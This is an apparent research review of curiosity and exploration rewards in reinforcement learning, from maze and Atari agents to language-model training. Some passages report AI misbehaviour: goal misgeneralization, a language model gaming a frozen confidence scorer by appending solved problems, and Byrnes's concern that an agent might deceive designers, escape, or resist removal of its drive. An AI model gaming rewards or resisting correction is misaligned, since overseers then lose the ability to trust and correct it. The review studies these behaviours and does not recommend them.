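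This could easily mislead an experimenter looking for learned salience. If a robot arm reaches for the red cube after a bonus for red, the bonus may be responsible, or the arm's network may have settled on the red grid by chance. Varying the rewarded colour, as in the proposed experiment, helps only with enough agents for these chance preferences to average out.

### Changing the target from inside the network

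While all of these experiments changed what the agent saw, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, changed what happened inside the network as it ran. They used a network trained by Langosco and colleagues that had usually found its cheese towards the top right of the maze, and identified eleven channels that tracked the cheese's location. A channel here is a grid of units covering the maze, and each unit's output is called its activation.

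Turner and colleagues could draw the mouse to a chosen spot nearby by changing one activation out of tens of thousands. This worked reliably when the spot was towards the upper right and less reliably elsewhere. Changing all the cheese channels together worked better than changing one.

In another test, Turner and colleagues replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in a different maze. When the cheese in that maze was at the bottom right, the mouse mostly did not go there. They report that it went instead to the top right, where the cheese had been in training. Apparently the mouse was also drawn to the training location itself, and went there when the signal about the cheese indicated an unfamiliar place.

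Turner also separated the mouse's attraction to the cheese from its attraction to the top-right corner more directly. He recorded the network's activity in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, then subtracted the difference whenever the network ran in that maze. The mouse then ignored the cheese. Adding a similar "top-right vector" drew the mouse to the corner in various mazes, and he could combine the two changes.

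Turner and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals, and that which one it pursues depends on the context. This seems more informative than simply calling an agent's goal right or wrong. An exploring agent might likewise keep an attraction left over from exploration alongside the intended goal and follow it only in certain layouts, so a test in a handful of rooms could miss it.

The cheese channels may represent only where the cheese is, rather than anything like wanting it. If someone moves a restaurant on a hungry person's map, the person will walk to the wrong street but be just as hungry. The effect of removing the cheese signal can be explained the same way, since a mouse that cannot detect cheese will ignore it even if it wants cheese. These interventions do show that the channels affect where the mouse goes, which observing their activity alone would not.

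### Pong and the trouble with heat maps

Researchers often study what a network attends to by making a heat map, in which the brightest parts of an image are those that most affect the network's output. They often call these saliency maps, though "saliency" also has other meanings. The Pong studies show that such a map can reveal little about what an agent is trying to do.

In the standard Atari version of Pong, the computer opponent always follows the ball, so its paddle's height is a good clue to the ball's height. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes agents trained against such an opponent. After about 6,000 rounds of training, they often won with the full 21 points. When the same agents faced a human, or an opponent that followed the ball only as it approached, they did no better than agents pressing buttons at random. They had probably learned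 to infer the ball's position from the opponent's paddle.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports an even simpler test. Agents that completely outplayed the opponent could not return the ball once the opponent was hidden. Yet their heat maps marked the ball and both paddles as important, as one would expect from a player who watches the ball and aims it past the opponent. Anyone relying on the maps would have thought the agents were playing sensibly.

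In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), a Pong agent beat the computer opponent over 95 percent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, a heat map highlighted almost nothing except the agent's own paddle. The paper attributes this to the ball and the opponent moving so predictably that the agent hardly needs to attend to them from one frame to the next, and treats it as a sign that the agent had adapted too closely to one opponent. That may well be right, but the conclusion depends on an argument about Pong as well as on the map.

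In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays capable but pursues the wrong goal. These agents play no better than chance, so they have mostly lost their skill. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* groups them with the CoinRun agent, but showing that they learned a wrong goal would require evidence that they capably pursue something else, such as matching the opponent's paddle wherever it goes.

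Heat maps are weak evidence about goals even when they are accurate, because an agent that seeks cheese and an agent that avoids it will both respond strongly to it. In principle, the sign of the effect should tell them apart, but Langosco and colleagues found the signs hard to interpret in CoinRun, where dangerous buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the critic's estimate. They therefore looked only at the size of the effect. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, though they concede that the coin might still have mattered somewhat.

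An object can affect an agent's choices without being something it seeks. A driver, for example, watches the kerb closely without wanting to reach it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite earlier work arguing that saliency maps are not enough to explain an agent's behaviour and that researchers should change the scene and see what the agent does. Most of what is known about these agents' goals comes from experiments that did this by moving the coin, making the wall permeable or hiding the opponent.

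### Finding the levels that expose a wrong goal

The 2 percent result suggests a remedy, which is to give the agent more levels in which the proxy and the true goal come apart. But a designer who does not know the proxy cannot simply write such levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave the search to a second program, called the adversary, which picks the levels on which the agent does worst compared with what was possible. The measure is regret:

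regret(π, θ) = max_π′ V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where V(π, θ) is the return of policy π in level θ, and the maximum is over all policies.

Ordinary training can miss a proxy that fails in only one level in a hundred, because those failures add so little to the average loss. But in those levels, the agent may earn nothing where a reward of about 1 was possible. An adversary that selects for high regret will choose them repeatedly, and the loss will then be close to 1.

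This training aims to minimize the worst regret the adversary can find, hence "minimax regret". Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy comes within ε of that minimum, its return will be within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level, that revealing levels are available, and that the reward in them is correct.

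The experiments used three small mazes and varied the share of revealing levels in training from none to all. In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training led to the wrong goal unless about 10 percent or more of the levels were revealing. The threshold was about the same in the maze with keys and chests. In the third maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the proxy goal was to reach the dish, 1 percent was enough.

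The minimax methods usually needed far fewer revealing levels. In the corner maze, all of them worked when 1 percent of levels were revealing. The strongest version, which could edit levels and used the exact regret, worked in all three mazes at every nonzero proportion tested, down to one level in 100,000. With no revealing levels, the methods could succeed only if their edits could create some.

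A designer will rarely know the exact regret, because that requires knowing the best possible score in each level. A more practical version uses the best score the agent has achieved in that level instead. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests maze. The revealing levels have few chests, so an agent is unlikely to get a high score in them by luck, and until it does, the estimated regret stays low even if the agent is doing badly. The search for revealing levels therefore still depends on the agent's own exploration.

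The choice of regret also matters because an impossible maze has zero regret, since no policy could have done better. When the adversary instead looked for levels with low scores, it collected mazes in which the cheese was walled off. In most runs, about 80 percent of the levels it kept were impossible, compared with about 18 percent of the ordinary corner levels. As with the noisy television, the program favored failures from which nothing could be learned.

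An experiment in the dish maze bears more directly on learned salience. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied how prominent the dish was in the mouse's observations, which are a stack of grids. One grid marks the cheese, and in the main experiments six identical grids marked the dish. With only one grid for the dish, every method was fairly resistant to learning the wrong goal, even when revealing levels were rare. Adding copies made ordinary training much more likely to produce the wrong goal, while the minimax methods remained about as resistant as before.

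A more prominent object can therefore be more likely to become a goal. This prominence is in the input, like a yellow object against a blue background, rather than salience the agent has learned. Still, these are the only experiments here that vary how much an object stands out and check which goal the agent learns. One could adapt them by marking the cheese and the dish equally and giving a curiosity bonus for the dish early in training.

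In the other result, agents trained in the dish maze with one revealing level in every thousand had learned the wrong goal after 200 million steps of ordinary training, but gradually stopped pursuing it as training continued. With rarer revealing levels, even 1.5 billion steps did not achieve what most minimax methods did in 200 million. There were only three runs per setting, but they suggest that an established wrong goal can fade if the agent keeps meeting situations where that goal fails, and that this can take a very long time if those situations are rare.

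### Exploring more widely to learn a skill

An agent's own exploration can also help it cope with new settings. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent on a cross-shaped grid has to reach the centre. Each of the four training versions has a different background colour and starts the agent at the end of a different arm.

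An agent that always takes the best route sees each colour with only one correct move, so it can learn "on blue, go down" without attending to its position. Weltevrede and colleagues found that ordinary agents learned all four versions perfectly but could not reliably reach the centre on a white background. Agents that began each training episode with up to eight random moves did much better, presumably because they had seen every colour in every position.

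Explore-Go, their general method, works on the same principle. At the start of each training episode, an exploration policy acts for a random number of steps. The main agent then takes over from wherever the exploration policy stopped, tries to complete the task, and learns only from the steps after the takeover. In tests, the main agent starts the task immediately.

One test of Explore-Go used Four Rooms, a grid of connected rooms with a goal in one of them, with 200 layouts for training and 200 new ones for testing. The exploration phase lasted up to 50 steps, and an episode could last 100. Over 20 runs, Explore-Go raised success in the new layouts for both learning algorithms tried there. It also helped in a first-person maze, where training used 4 possible goal locations and the test used 14.

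Another method, which kept exploring throughout training, covered more of the possible situations than Explore-Go but did worse in new layouts and had less accurate value estimates. Weltevrede and colleagues suggest that wide experience helps most when the agent also learns accurate values for the situations it visits. In an earlier version, *Explore-Go* (2024), the method improved performance in only some games from Procgen, the suite used for the coin, cheese and key experiments. It may not have helped in the others because the exploration phase did not lead to interesting new starting points.

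All of these tests measure whether an agent keeps its skill. An agent that gets lost on a white background is not capably pursuing some other goal, so fixing that failure provides little evidence about goal misgeneralization.

Wider exploration might still prevent a wrong goal if the training levels contain the evidence and the agent has been missing it. In a maze with cheese on one dish and an empty dish down a side corridor, an agent that never enters the corridor cannot learn that dishes are worthless on their own. Explore-Go would sometimes start the agent in that corridor. In CoinRun, the coin is at the end of every training level, so starting from more places would do little to help the agent distinguish the coin from the end of the level. The experiment with keys has the same limitation, because a spare key cannot arise in training.

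The agents in Four Rooms received a curiosity bonus based on visit counts, unlike those trained by Langosco and colleagues. The bonus was at most 0.01, compared with 1 for reaching the goal, and an agent could earn it only once per episode for the same action in the same state. Weltevrede and colleagues gave it to both ordinary and Explore-Go agents and reported how often they reached the goal, but had no comparison group trained without a bonus. If some of the unsuccessful agents had wandered off to look at unfamiliar rooms, these success rates would not distinguish them from agents that were lost.

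## Simulations and arguments on whether exploration needs a lasting drive

The simplest way to avoid a leftover preference is to remove the curiosity bonus once the agent knows its environment. This works only if the agent eventually stops needing the bonus, and in some environments it never does. The clearest evidence comes from simulations that test many reward functions and keep the one that makes an agent do best at its real task.

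### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separate the true goal from the reward an agent learns from. They call the true goal fitness, by analogy with evolution, and look for the reward function with the highest average fitness:

r* = argmax_r E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of an agent's whole life, spent learning from the reward r, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and the average is over all the environments the agent might be born into. The best reward does not have to resemble fitness.

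In one of their worlds, a simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid. Each row is a corridor, open on the left and closed on the right, and one corridor has a worm at its closed end. The bird perceives only its own position, whether it is hungry, and whether there is a worm on its square. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the closed end of one of the other two corridors and stays there until the bird finds it. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

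The bird counts what has followed each of its actions, and at every step it follows the best plan according to those counts. But it wrongly treats what it perceives now as all there is to know. It cannot represent that it has just eaten the worm here and that the next one must therefore be somewhere else.

Suppose the only reward is for eating. The bird wanders at random until it finds a worm, say in the top corridor, and eats it. By its counts, entering that square has led to a worm one time out of one, and entering any other square never has. The best plan by those counts is to step out and come back in. The square is now empty, so the estimate drops to one in two. After nine empty visits it is one in ten, which is still higher than the estimate of zero for every other square, so the bird goes back again. The true chance is zero, because the new worm is in another corridor.

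Birds with this reward ate 1.086 worms on average in their whole lives. Birds that moved at random ate 60.5.

The best reward that the search found was

0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. An action it took two steps ago earns half the novelty payment, and one it took 100 steps ago earns 99 percent of it. Birds with this reward searched the corridors systematically and ate 408.7 worms, about one every 24 steps. Their estimates of where the food was were still wrong, but the novelty payment was large enough to override them.

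This reward has to last the bird's whole life because nothing the bird learns makes it unnecessary. The worm keeps moving, and the bird can never represent where it has already looked. Singh and colleagues point out that potential-based shaping could not help, because its influence fades with learning and the bird would return to the plan that got it stuck.

In the simulation, each reward stayed fixed for the bird's whole life. The bird works out a new plan from its current reward at every step, so its preference for novelty would presumably disappear as soon as the novelty term was removed. The simulation therefore gives a reason to keep an exploration reward, but no evidence that a preference can outlast the reward that produced it.

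A second world shows the effect of limited time. An agent can open two boxes, and food appears in them only in the second half of its 20,000-step life. Of the 54,000 reward functions Singh and colleagues tried, the best gave −0.05 for an ordinary hungry step and −0.01 for a hungry step just after opening a box. Opening boxes was therefore the least penalized thing a hungry agent could do, so it practised for 10,000 steps before there was anything to eat.

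Some other rewards made agents keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents did not take the time to eat. The search rejected these rewards because it scored rewards by how many meals the agents ate, a check that is missing when a designer picks a bonus by intuition.

### Drives that end by themselves

Not every search ends with a permanent drive. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, gave agents four artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up, to drop them, and to open or close doors and boxes. Each need h starts at 0.5 in every episode, and the agent earns reward by reducing the total

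V = Σ w h²

where w is the weight of each need. The search chose the weights, how far each event reduces a need, and how fast the need grows back.

In the reward it selected, picking things up has a weight of 0.632. The first pickup takes the need to pick things up from 0.5 to zero and earns 0.632 × 0.25, or about 0.16. The need never grows back within the episode, so later pickups earn nothing. The same is true of dropping things and opening doors. Only the need for new views grows back, and it takes about 258 steps to do so completely.

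This reward helped on a task that the search had not used, in which the agent must fetch a key from a side room and then open a locked door. The average success rate over training was 46 percent, against 6 percent with an ordinary novelty bonus and 0.4 percent with task reward alone. But only 4 of 20 agents had mastered the task by the end, compared with all 20 when a hand-made reward was tied to the key and the locked door. Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that opening the first ordinary door uses up the agent's drive to open doors before it reaches the locked one, which would mean that a drive can also end too soon.

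Metoyer then trained new agents on one of the original tasks with an extra action that set all four needs to zero. One press at the start of an episode gives a reward of 0.64, the most available from the four needs at that point. Average success fell from 83 percent to 14 percent, below the 29 percent that other agents reached with no added reward. Late in training the agents pressed on 8 percent of steps, less than the 14 percent expected from random behaviour, so compulsive pressing does not explain the drop. More likely, each press used up the reward that would otherwise have led them to the key and the door.

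These agents had the extra action from the start, so this is a case of a badly chosen reward, not a leftover preference. It still shows a limit of reward search, which can rule out only the failures that occur in the environments it uses.

### Rewards that change as the agent learns

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, adjust the bonus during training instead of trying out thousands of fixed ones. If θ stands for the settings of the policy and η for those of the bonus, each round makes two updates:

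θ′ = θ + α ∇_θ J_total(θ)

η′ = η + β ∇_η J_task(θ′)

J is the expected return, ∇ gives the direction in which it rises fastest, and α and β set the size of each update. The policy is first updated to earn more total reward, including the bonus. The bonus is then updated in the direction that would have made the new policy earn more task reward. In principle, this can shrink a bonus that has stopped helping.

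The learned bonus improved scores in all 15 Atari games tested, though its weight was tuned for each game. It also helped in four of five simulated-robot tasks with delayed rewards and hurt in the fifth. In three of the five, robots trained on the learned bonus alone did about as well as robots that also received the task reward, so the bonus must have contained much information about the task. The bonus also varied with the situation rather than always favoring the same actions.

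A follow-up paper, *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019), shows more clearly when curiosity should end. Each agent begins with a random policy and lives for many episodes, and the next agent inherits only the reward function. That function is a neural network that takes the agent's entire history as input, so it can reward something early in the agent's life and stop rewarding it later.

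In one environment, an invisible goal stays in the same place throughout an agent's life but moves between lives. The learned reward encouraged agents to visit new places until they found the goal, and then to go straight there. A visit-count bonus and a prediction-error bonus both kept drawing agents away from the goal after they found it.

In another, object A was worth anything from −1 to 1, B was never worth more than zero, and C was never worth less than zero. The learned reward led agents to try A and C once each and then return to the better one, and it penalized B throughout. When the researchers added a key that was worth nothing but opened the boxes holding the rewards, the learned reward encouraged agents to fetch it. Fetching the key was correct in every life the reward had been trained on. In a world with spare keys, the same reward might well produce the useless key-collecting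 that Langosco and colleagues saw.

The last environment swapped the values of A and C every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward began to penalize the agent for choosing its current favourite, which made its behaviour more random and helped it adapt.

The worm and invisible goal cases together suggest that an exploration reward should last as long as there is something useful that the agent doesn't know and wouldn't otherwise look for. That is a short time when there is one fixed goal, but the agent's whole lifetime when the worm moves and the agent has no memory.

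A drive can also last while its objects keep changing. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, describes an agent that picks its own goals by how much better than expected they will turn out:

U_g = V_g − V̂_g

where V_g is the true value of pursuing goal g and V̂_g is the agent's current estimate. If reaching the end of a maze is worth 1 and the agent expects 0.2, the goal has a pull of 0.8. Once the agent knows the route and expects 1, the pull is zero. Such an agent would always be looking for something new to achieve, but no particular object would keep its attraction.

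### Exploring because information is useful

The simulated bird needed a taste for novelty because it could not work out that looking elsewhere would lead to food, but a more capable agent might be able to work this out. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that people conflate three things: the curiosity we enjoy for its own sake, the drive that evolution gave us, and the behaviour that this drive produces.

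1. To achieve anything difficult, an agent must learn about the world, which includes noticing surprises and investigating them.
2. An agent can do this because it expects the knowledge to be useful. In the same way, it can avoid walking in front of trucks because it couldn't fetch the coffee if one hit it, and it needs no fear of death for that.
3. So the fact that an agent must behave curiously does not show that it will value curiosity for itself.

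This is a claim about what is possible, and Soares says explicitly that an AI might still develop something like a human drive.

One reader replied to him that a superintelligent system could arrive at curious behaviour by planning, but asked how it would become superintelligent. A learner that doesn't yet know much can't easily judge which information will be useful. Another reader argued that curiosity emerges only where it helps the agent. For that, the world must be unpredictable but not hopelessly so, and the agent must have a memory and live long enough to benefit from what it learns. Agents that pool their experience might need hardly any curiosity of their own.

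Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested conditions much like these. They trained a language model to choose among three slot machines, with the winnings as its only reward. Each set of machines kept the same odds for 30 rounds on average before a new set replaced it. On a scale where 0 is choosing at random and 1 is always choosing the best machine, the agent scored 0.70. Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws a plausible estimate of each machine's payout and plays the machine with the highest one, scored 0.61.

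The agent scored no better than chance when the machines changed after every round, which made anything it had learned useless, and also when it could remember only a few recent events. In a small maze with hidden hazards, cutting the agent's memory to a quarter reduced its score from 0.67 to 0.12.

These results support Soares's second premise, with one complication. Rentschler and Roberts also trained an agent to maximize only the current round's reward, which gave it no incentive to gather information for later. It still explored the slot machines about as well. They suspect that its value estimates vary almost at random when it has little evidence, which would resemble Thompson sampling. If they are right, this agent explored without a preference for novelty or a plan to use what it learned. In the maze, the same change lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41, so training on later rewards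 did seem to matter there.

Other agents have also learned when to stop exploring. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one that learned to make a single exploratory choice that gave no reward, then exploit what it had learned, on a particular family of slot machines. Zheng and colleagues compared their learned reward with a policy trained on task reward alone to do well over whole lifetimes. The policy performed better, and did so well from the start of each new life. But it coped badly when they reversed the directions of its movements, whereas new agents could still learn from the learned reward.

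None of this fully explains how an agent learns to explore in the first place. Rentschler and Roberts trained their agent on records of completely random actions and filled its memory with random experience before each test, so the initial exploration was random. Random actions are good enough with three slot machines, but they would rarely complete a task that needs 20 correct choices in a row. *MetaCURE* (2020) points out that an agent has to explore effectively while it is still learning how to explore. The method adds a reward for gaining information about which task the agent is facing, and early in training this reward works much like ordinary curiosity.

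### Choosing when to switch curiosity off

Byrnes's argument centres on the difficulty of getting started. His first premise is that a learning system may need an innate curiosity drive to become a powerful general intelligence. His second is the danger described earlier, which he illustrates with the extreme example of an AI so curious about the digits of π that it covers the Earth with computers to calculate more of them. His third is that a sufficiently intelligent system no longer needs the drive, and that removing it should eventually make the system more capable. He concludes that the designer should include curiosity at first and remove it later.

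Byrnes acknowledges that the timing is the weak point, and he has no great answer to it. Designers may have to find the right moment by trial and error, and some of the systems they test may be trying to deceive them or escape.

Byrnes also argues in his essay that most goals give a capable agent a reason to prevent changes to its goals, since it will achieve less of what it now wants if it stops wanting it. The same reasoning should apply to an agent that has come to value satisfying its curiosity. This makes removing the drive late look worse, because the agent might try to stop the designer from removing it or from training away whatever was left of it.

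Byrnes's and Soares's views are broadly compatible, because Soares is describing what a mature mind could do without and Byrnes is worried about how a mind matures. They would disagree only if random behaviour, human data or task reward were enough to produce a powerful agent, in which case Byrnes's first premise would be false. The slot-machine agent is weak evidence that any of these is enough. It started from a language model trained on a huge amount of human text, so it already knew a lot, and its task was very easy.

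### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, whose maze experiments came up earlier, developed shard theory to explain how people acquire values. It assumes that genes can't directly specify an attitude to something like death, because the concept can form in different places in different brains. They can specify simpler things, such as a reward for the taste of sugar.

When a reward arrives, learning strengthens whatever mental activity led to it. A baby that gets juice after reaching for a pouch becomes more likely to reach for the next pouch it sees. Over time this produces many separate tendencies, or shards. Each becomes active in situations like the ones that formed it and inclines the person toward plans that would have led to that reward in the past. Shards also affect where a person goes and what they try, and therefore what later experience can reinforce. This means an early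 reward can have a lasting influence even if it later stops.

If artificial agents learn similarly, a curiosity bonus given early in training could have effects that outlast it. The delivery robot might acquire a door-opening shard in its first week and a parcel-delivering shard later, and the two would compete whenever the robot saw a door. Turner's mouse, which was drawn both to the cheese and to the corner where the cheese used to be, looks rather similar.

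One published objection to the theory is that genes must influence values more than it seems to allow, because twin studies suggest that many human biases, including political attitudes, are partly heritable. Turner replies that genes could have this influence indirectly, by changing how parts of the brain learn. Mathematical ability, for example, is also heritable, though presumably no gene encodes mathematics.

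A version of the objection also applies to artificial agents, although they have no genes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained maze agents that earned their reward in the same way but ended up with different preferences, so an agent's reinforcement history does not determine its preferences.

The theory's imprecision is a more serious problem for the question of leftover preferences. Even a sympathetic reader has asked for a definition precise enough to give specific predictions, and for evidence on whether the neurons in one shard can later become part of another. Without these, the theory does not predict how quickly a shard should fade once nothing reinforces it.

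### What should happen when the bonus ends

Suppose the robot's designer removes the bonus for new rooms, trains it on parcels alone for a while, and then moves it to a new building. In some tests the parcels are in unknown rooms, so opening doors is useful. In others the robot has a complete map and knows how to use it.

On Soares's account, a capable robot could open doors when it needs information and ignore them when it has the map. He claims only that a mind can do without the drive, so a robot that kept opening doors despite having the map would not refute him. Capable agents trained without a bonus would count against his claim if they regularly failed to look for information they needed.

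If Byrnes is right, the result depends on when the designer removed the bonus. A robot that lost it too early should be bad at finding its way around any new building, while one that lost it late enough should do as well as before or better. Forbes, Wang and colleagues trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge whose scores collapsed as the bonus faded. This fits early removal, although those agents were nothing like the powerful planners Byrnes has in mind. He makes no definite prediction about useless doors.

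Shard theory suggests that the robot will sometimes open doors even when it has the map, mainly in places that resemble those where it used to earn the bonus. The effect should be stronger if the parcel training rarely took it to such places. Value left over from ordinary temporal-difference learning could cause the same behaviour, so observing it would not favour either account. The order of training might be more informative. Two robots could be given the same amounts of bonus training and parcel training in opposite orders, then left for a long time among useless doors while still exploring and learning. Under simple value learning, they should end up alike. A lasting difference would favour an account in which early history matters.

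The reward-search simulations suggest that the robot would probably deliver fewer parcels after the bonus ends if parcels keep turning up in unpredictable rooms and it can't remember where it has already looked. It would then be in the same position as the bird, and the designer would have good reason to restore the bonus or, better, give the robot a memory.

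## Exploration rewards in language models

A language model learns from a huge amount of human text before it begins reinforcement learning, so it can often solve some of its training problems before it receives any reward, unlike the agents that never find the first key in Montezuma's Revenge. Designers have therefore mostly relied on the randomness in the model's answers for exploration, although several groups added bonuses for it in 2025 and 2026.

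### Learning from sampled answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program checks each one, for example by comparing its final number with the known solution. A common version, GRPO, gives answer i the score

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where r_i is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each correct answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, there is nothing to tell them apart and the model learns nothing from the problem.

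Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) write in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* that this training "can only reinforce what the model samples". A method that the model uses once in a thousand attempts will appear in only about 1.6 percent of groups of 16. But each update changes what the model samples next, so a rare method becomes more common when it succeeds, which loosens the limit.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets language models solve new kinds of problems. Punjwani and Goldblum cite work in which models without this training solved more problems than trained ones when both had many attempts, which suggests that training narrows what a model can do. They also cite work in which models learned to solve new problems through long training or by combining existing skills. There is stronger evidence that a model's answers become less varied early in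 training, which most novelty bonuses are meant to counteract.

### Why sampling is not curiosity

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) argues that current language-model agents explore randomly rather than curiously. A model's weights are fixed once training ends, so drawing more samples or making each choice more random changes what the model writes but not what it would predict about the world given the same input.

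They set four conditions for curiosity. The agent must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions during the task, choose actions partly because they should improve the predictions, and retain the improvement when the observations are no longer in its input. For open-ended work they add a fifth, that the agent choose its own questions. A curious agent studying a new material, for example, might generate many hypotheses and first run the experiment that best distinguished between them, rather than test them in arbitrary order.

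By this standard, a bonus for unusual answers does not make a model curious, because the bonus depends on the model's own output rather than on anything the environment does. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning changes the weights, but point out that it does so between episodes, not in response to what the agent has just seen. This requirement is strict, since many of the Atari agents described earlier also improved their predictions gradually, over many episodes.

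The kind of leftover preference to look for depends on what the exploration bonus rewards. An agent rewarded for finding unfamiliar rooms might learn to value doors, while a language model rewarded for producing unfamiliar sentences seems more likely to keep a habit of writing in a certain way.

Amayuelas and colleagues also propose a test that could reveal a preference left over from a curiosity bonus. When two actions are about equally useful for the task, a curious agent should choose the more informative one, and it should stop favouring that action when the experimenter removes the curiosity signal. An agent whose preference had outlasted the bonus would keep favouring it.

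### Bonuses for unusual answers

*CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for answers that are surprising by the model's own probabilities. The bonus is the average surprisal of the answer's tokens, the short pieces of text that the model produces one at a time. If the model gave each token a probability of 0.8, the bonus would be 0.22 before scaling, and at 0.5 it would be 0.69. A cap limits the bonus to a fraction of the reward for correctness, so the bonus cannot offset the penalty for a wrong answer.

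When a model with four billion parameters was trained on mathematics problems, the bonus raised its average score on four benchmarks from 48.2 to 50.6. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, the share of problems it solved within 16 attempts rose from 41.9 to 48.5 percent. The bonus also reduced overconfidence. The model was at first more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, and this difference disappeared during training without the bonus but remained with it.

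The gain depended on ending the bonus. A model that received the bonus at full strength throughout scored 48.2, no better than one that never received it. Fading the bonus gradually gave 48.7 or 49.7, depending on the schedule, and keeping it strong before removing it abruptly gave the best result. By contrast, *What You Think is What You See* reports that its agents did better, especially late in training, with a reset that kept their curiosity bonus from fading too early. Those agents navigated puzzles and simulated spaces, where there may be more left to discover.

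A bonus for answers that are unlikely under the current model is partly self-limiting, because it shrinks as training makes those answers more likely. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) instead measures how unlikely an answer is under a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and gives the bonus only to correct answers. After training with this bonus, the model solved 36 percent of a set of hard mathematics problems within 32 attempts, compared with 29 percent after the same training without the bonus and 23 percent before training.

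The frozen copy keeps the target steady, but it also lets the model keep earning a bonus for an odd phrase no matter how often it repeats it. Ngo and colleagues' rule of thumb implies that this consistency should make a lasting habit more likely, though the experiment did not test for one.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, reward correct answers for differing from other answers in their group, in wording or in the formulas they use. The largest gain was 6.7 percentage points in the share of 2025 AIME problems solved within 32 attempts. They describe the bonus as potential-based shaping and offer a proof that it leaves the best policies unchanged.

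That guarantee does not hold, because answers end and nothing cancels the last potential. Hu and colleagues derive that the remaining term is the diversity of the finished answer. Two correct answers can therefore earn different total rewards. A model that always gives the same correct solution would be optimal under the task reward alone, but with the bonus it no longer is. Limiting the bonus to correct answers at least prevents the model from earning it with nonsense. Punjwani and Goldblum had this problem when they rewarded novelty in every answer, and their training became unstable.

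A bonus can also depend on what an agent finds. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching for text, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. One version earned another 0.1 for retrieving a set of passages that no other attempt in the same batch had retrieved. The version without the bonus expanded the range of problems it could solve by more. The comparison is not quite fair, because a hardware conflict stopped the bonus run after 700 of its 1,000 steps. But a novelty bonus probably had little to add, since the original model already tried 40 to 45 different series of searches per problem.

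### Damage that the task reward cannot detect

Punjwani and Goldblum adapted random network distillation to language models by applying it to the model's internal activity as it processes an answer. When they added the resulting exploration bonus directly to standard training, their smallest model averaged 45.1 percent on five mathematics benchmarks, slightly below the 45.6 percent it reached without the bonus. Scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and instruction following fell modestly below their levels before reinforcement learning.

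They explain that a mathematics reward covers only a small part of what a language model can do. A model "could forget most of Wikipedia and still achieve high reward", so the reward doesn't measure such damage and can't repair it.

By the same argument, an unwanted habit might survive the end of a bonus. If the habit makes no difference to the model's mathematics scores, further training on mathematics does not directly penalize it. The curiosity object in the earlier illustration kept its value for a similar reason. Punjwani and Goldblum did not test this by continuing to train the damaged model without the bonus.

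Instead, they give the bonus only to separate explorer models, not to the model they intend to use. A filter then selects the shortest acceptable correct answer to each problem, up to 500 answers per round. A student model learns to imitate these answers and then trains on correctness alone. After several rounds, the smallest student averaged 51.8 percent with the same reinforcement learning budget.

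By the fourth round, the students' reasoning strategies were nearly as varied as the explorers', but their wording had become less varied. The students never received the bonus themselves, and choosing the shortest answers may have removed much of the unusual wording before they saw it. The change in wording is therefore weak evidence that a superficial habit fades once its reward is gone.

### Rewards for confidence

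Some methods reward a model for confidence in its answers. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) notes that most exploration methods do the opposite and make behaviour more random. Confidence rewards are therefore intrinsic rewards but not curiosity bonuses. They are relevant here because their side effects have been conspicuous.

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with three billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems without the answers. Its only reward was its own certainty about each next token. Its score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 54.4 to 61.2 percent, close to the 63.6 percent it reached when trained with the correct answers. On a programming benchmark, it scored 15.3 percent, compared with 8.5 percent for the model trained with answers. It also wrote considerably longer responses.

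In another run, a fixed copy of the original model scored how certain the answers were. After about 100 updates, the model in training began adding an already solved problem to the end of its answer, which raised its certainty score. The responses suddenly became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the scoring model changed along with the model in training.

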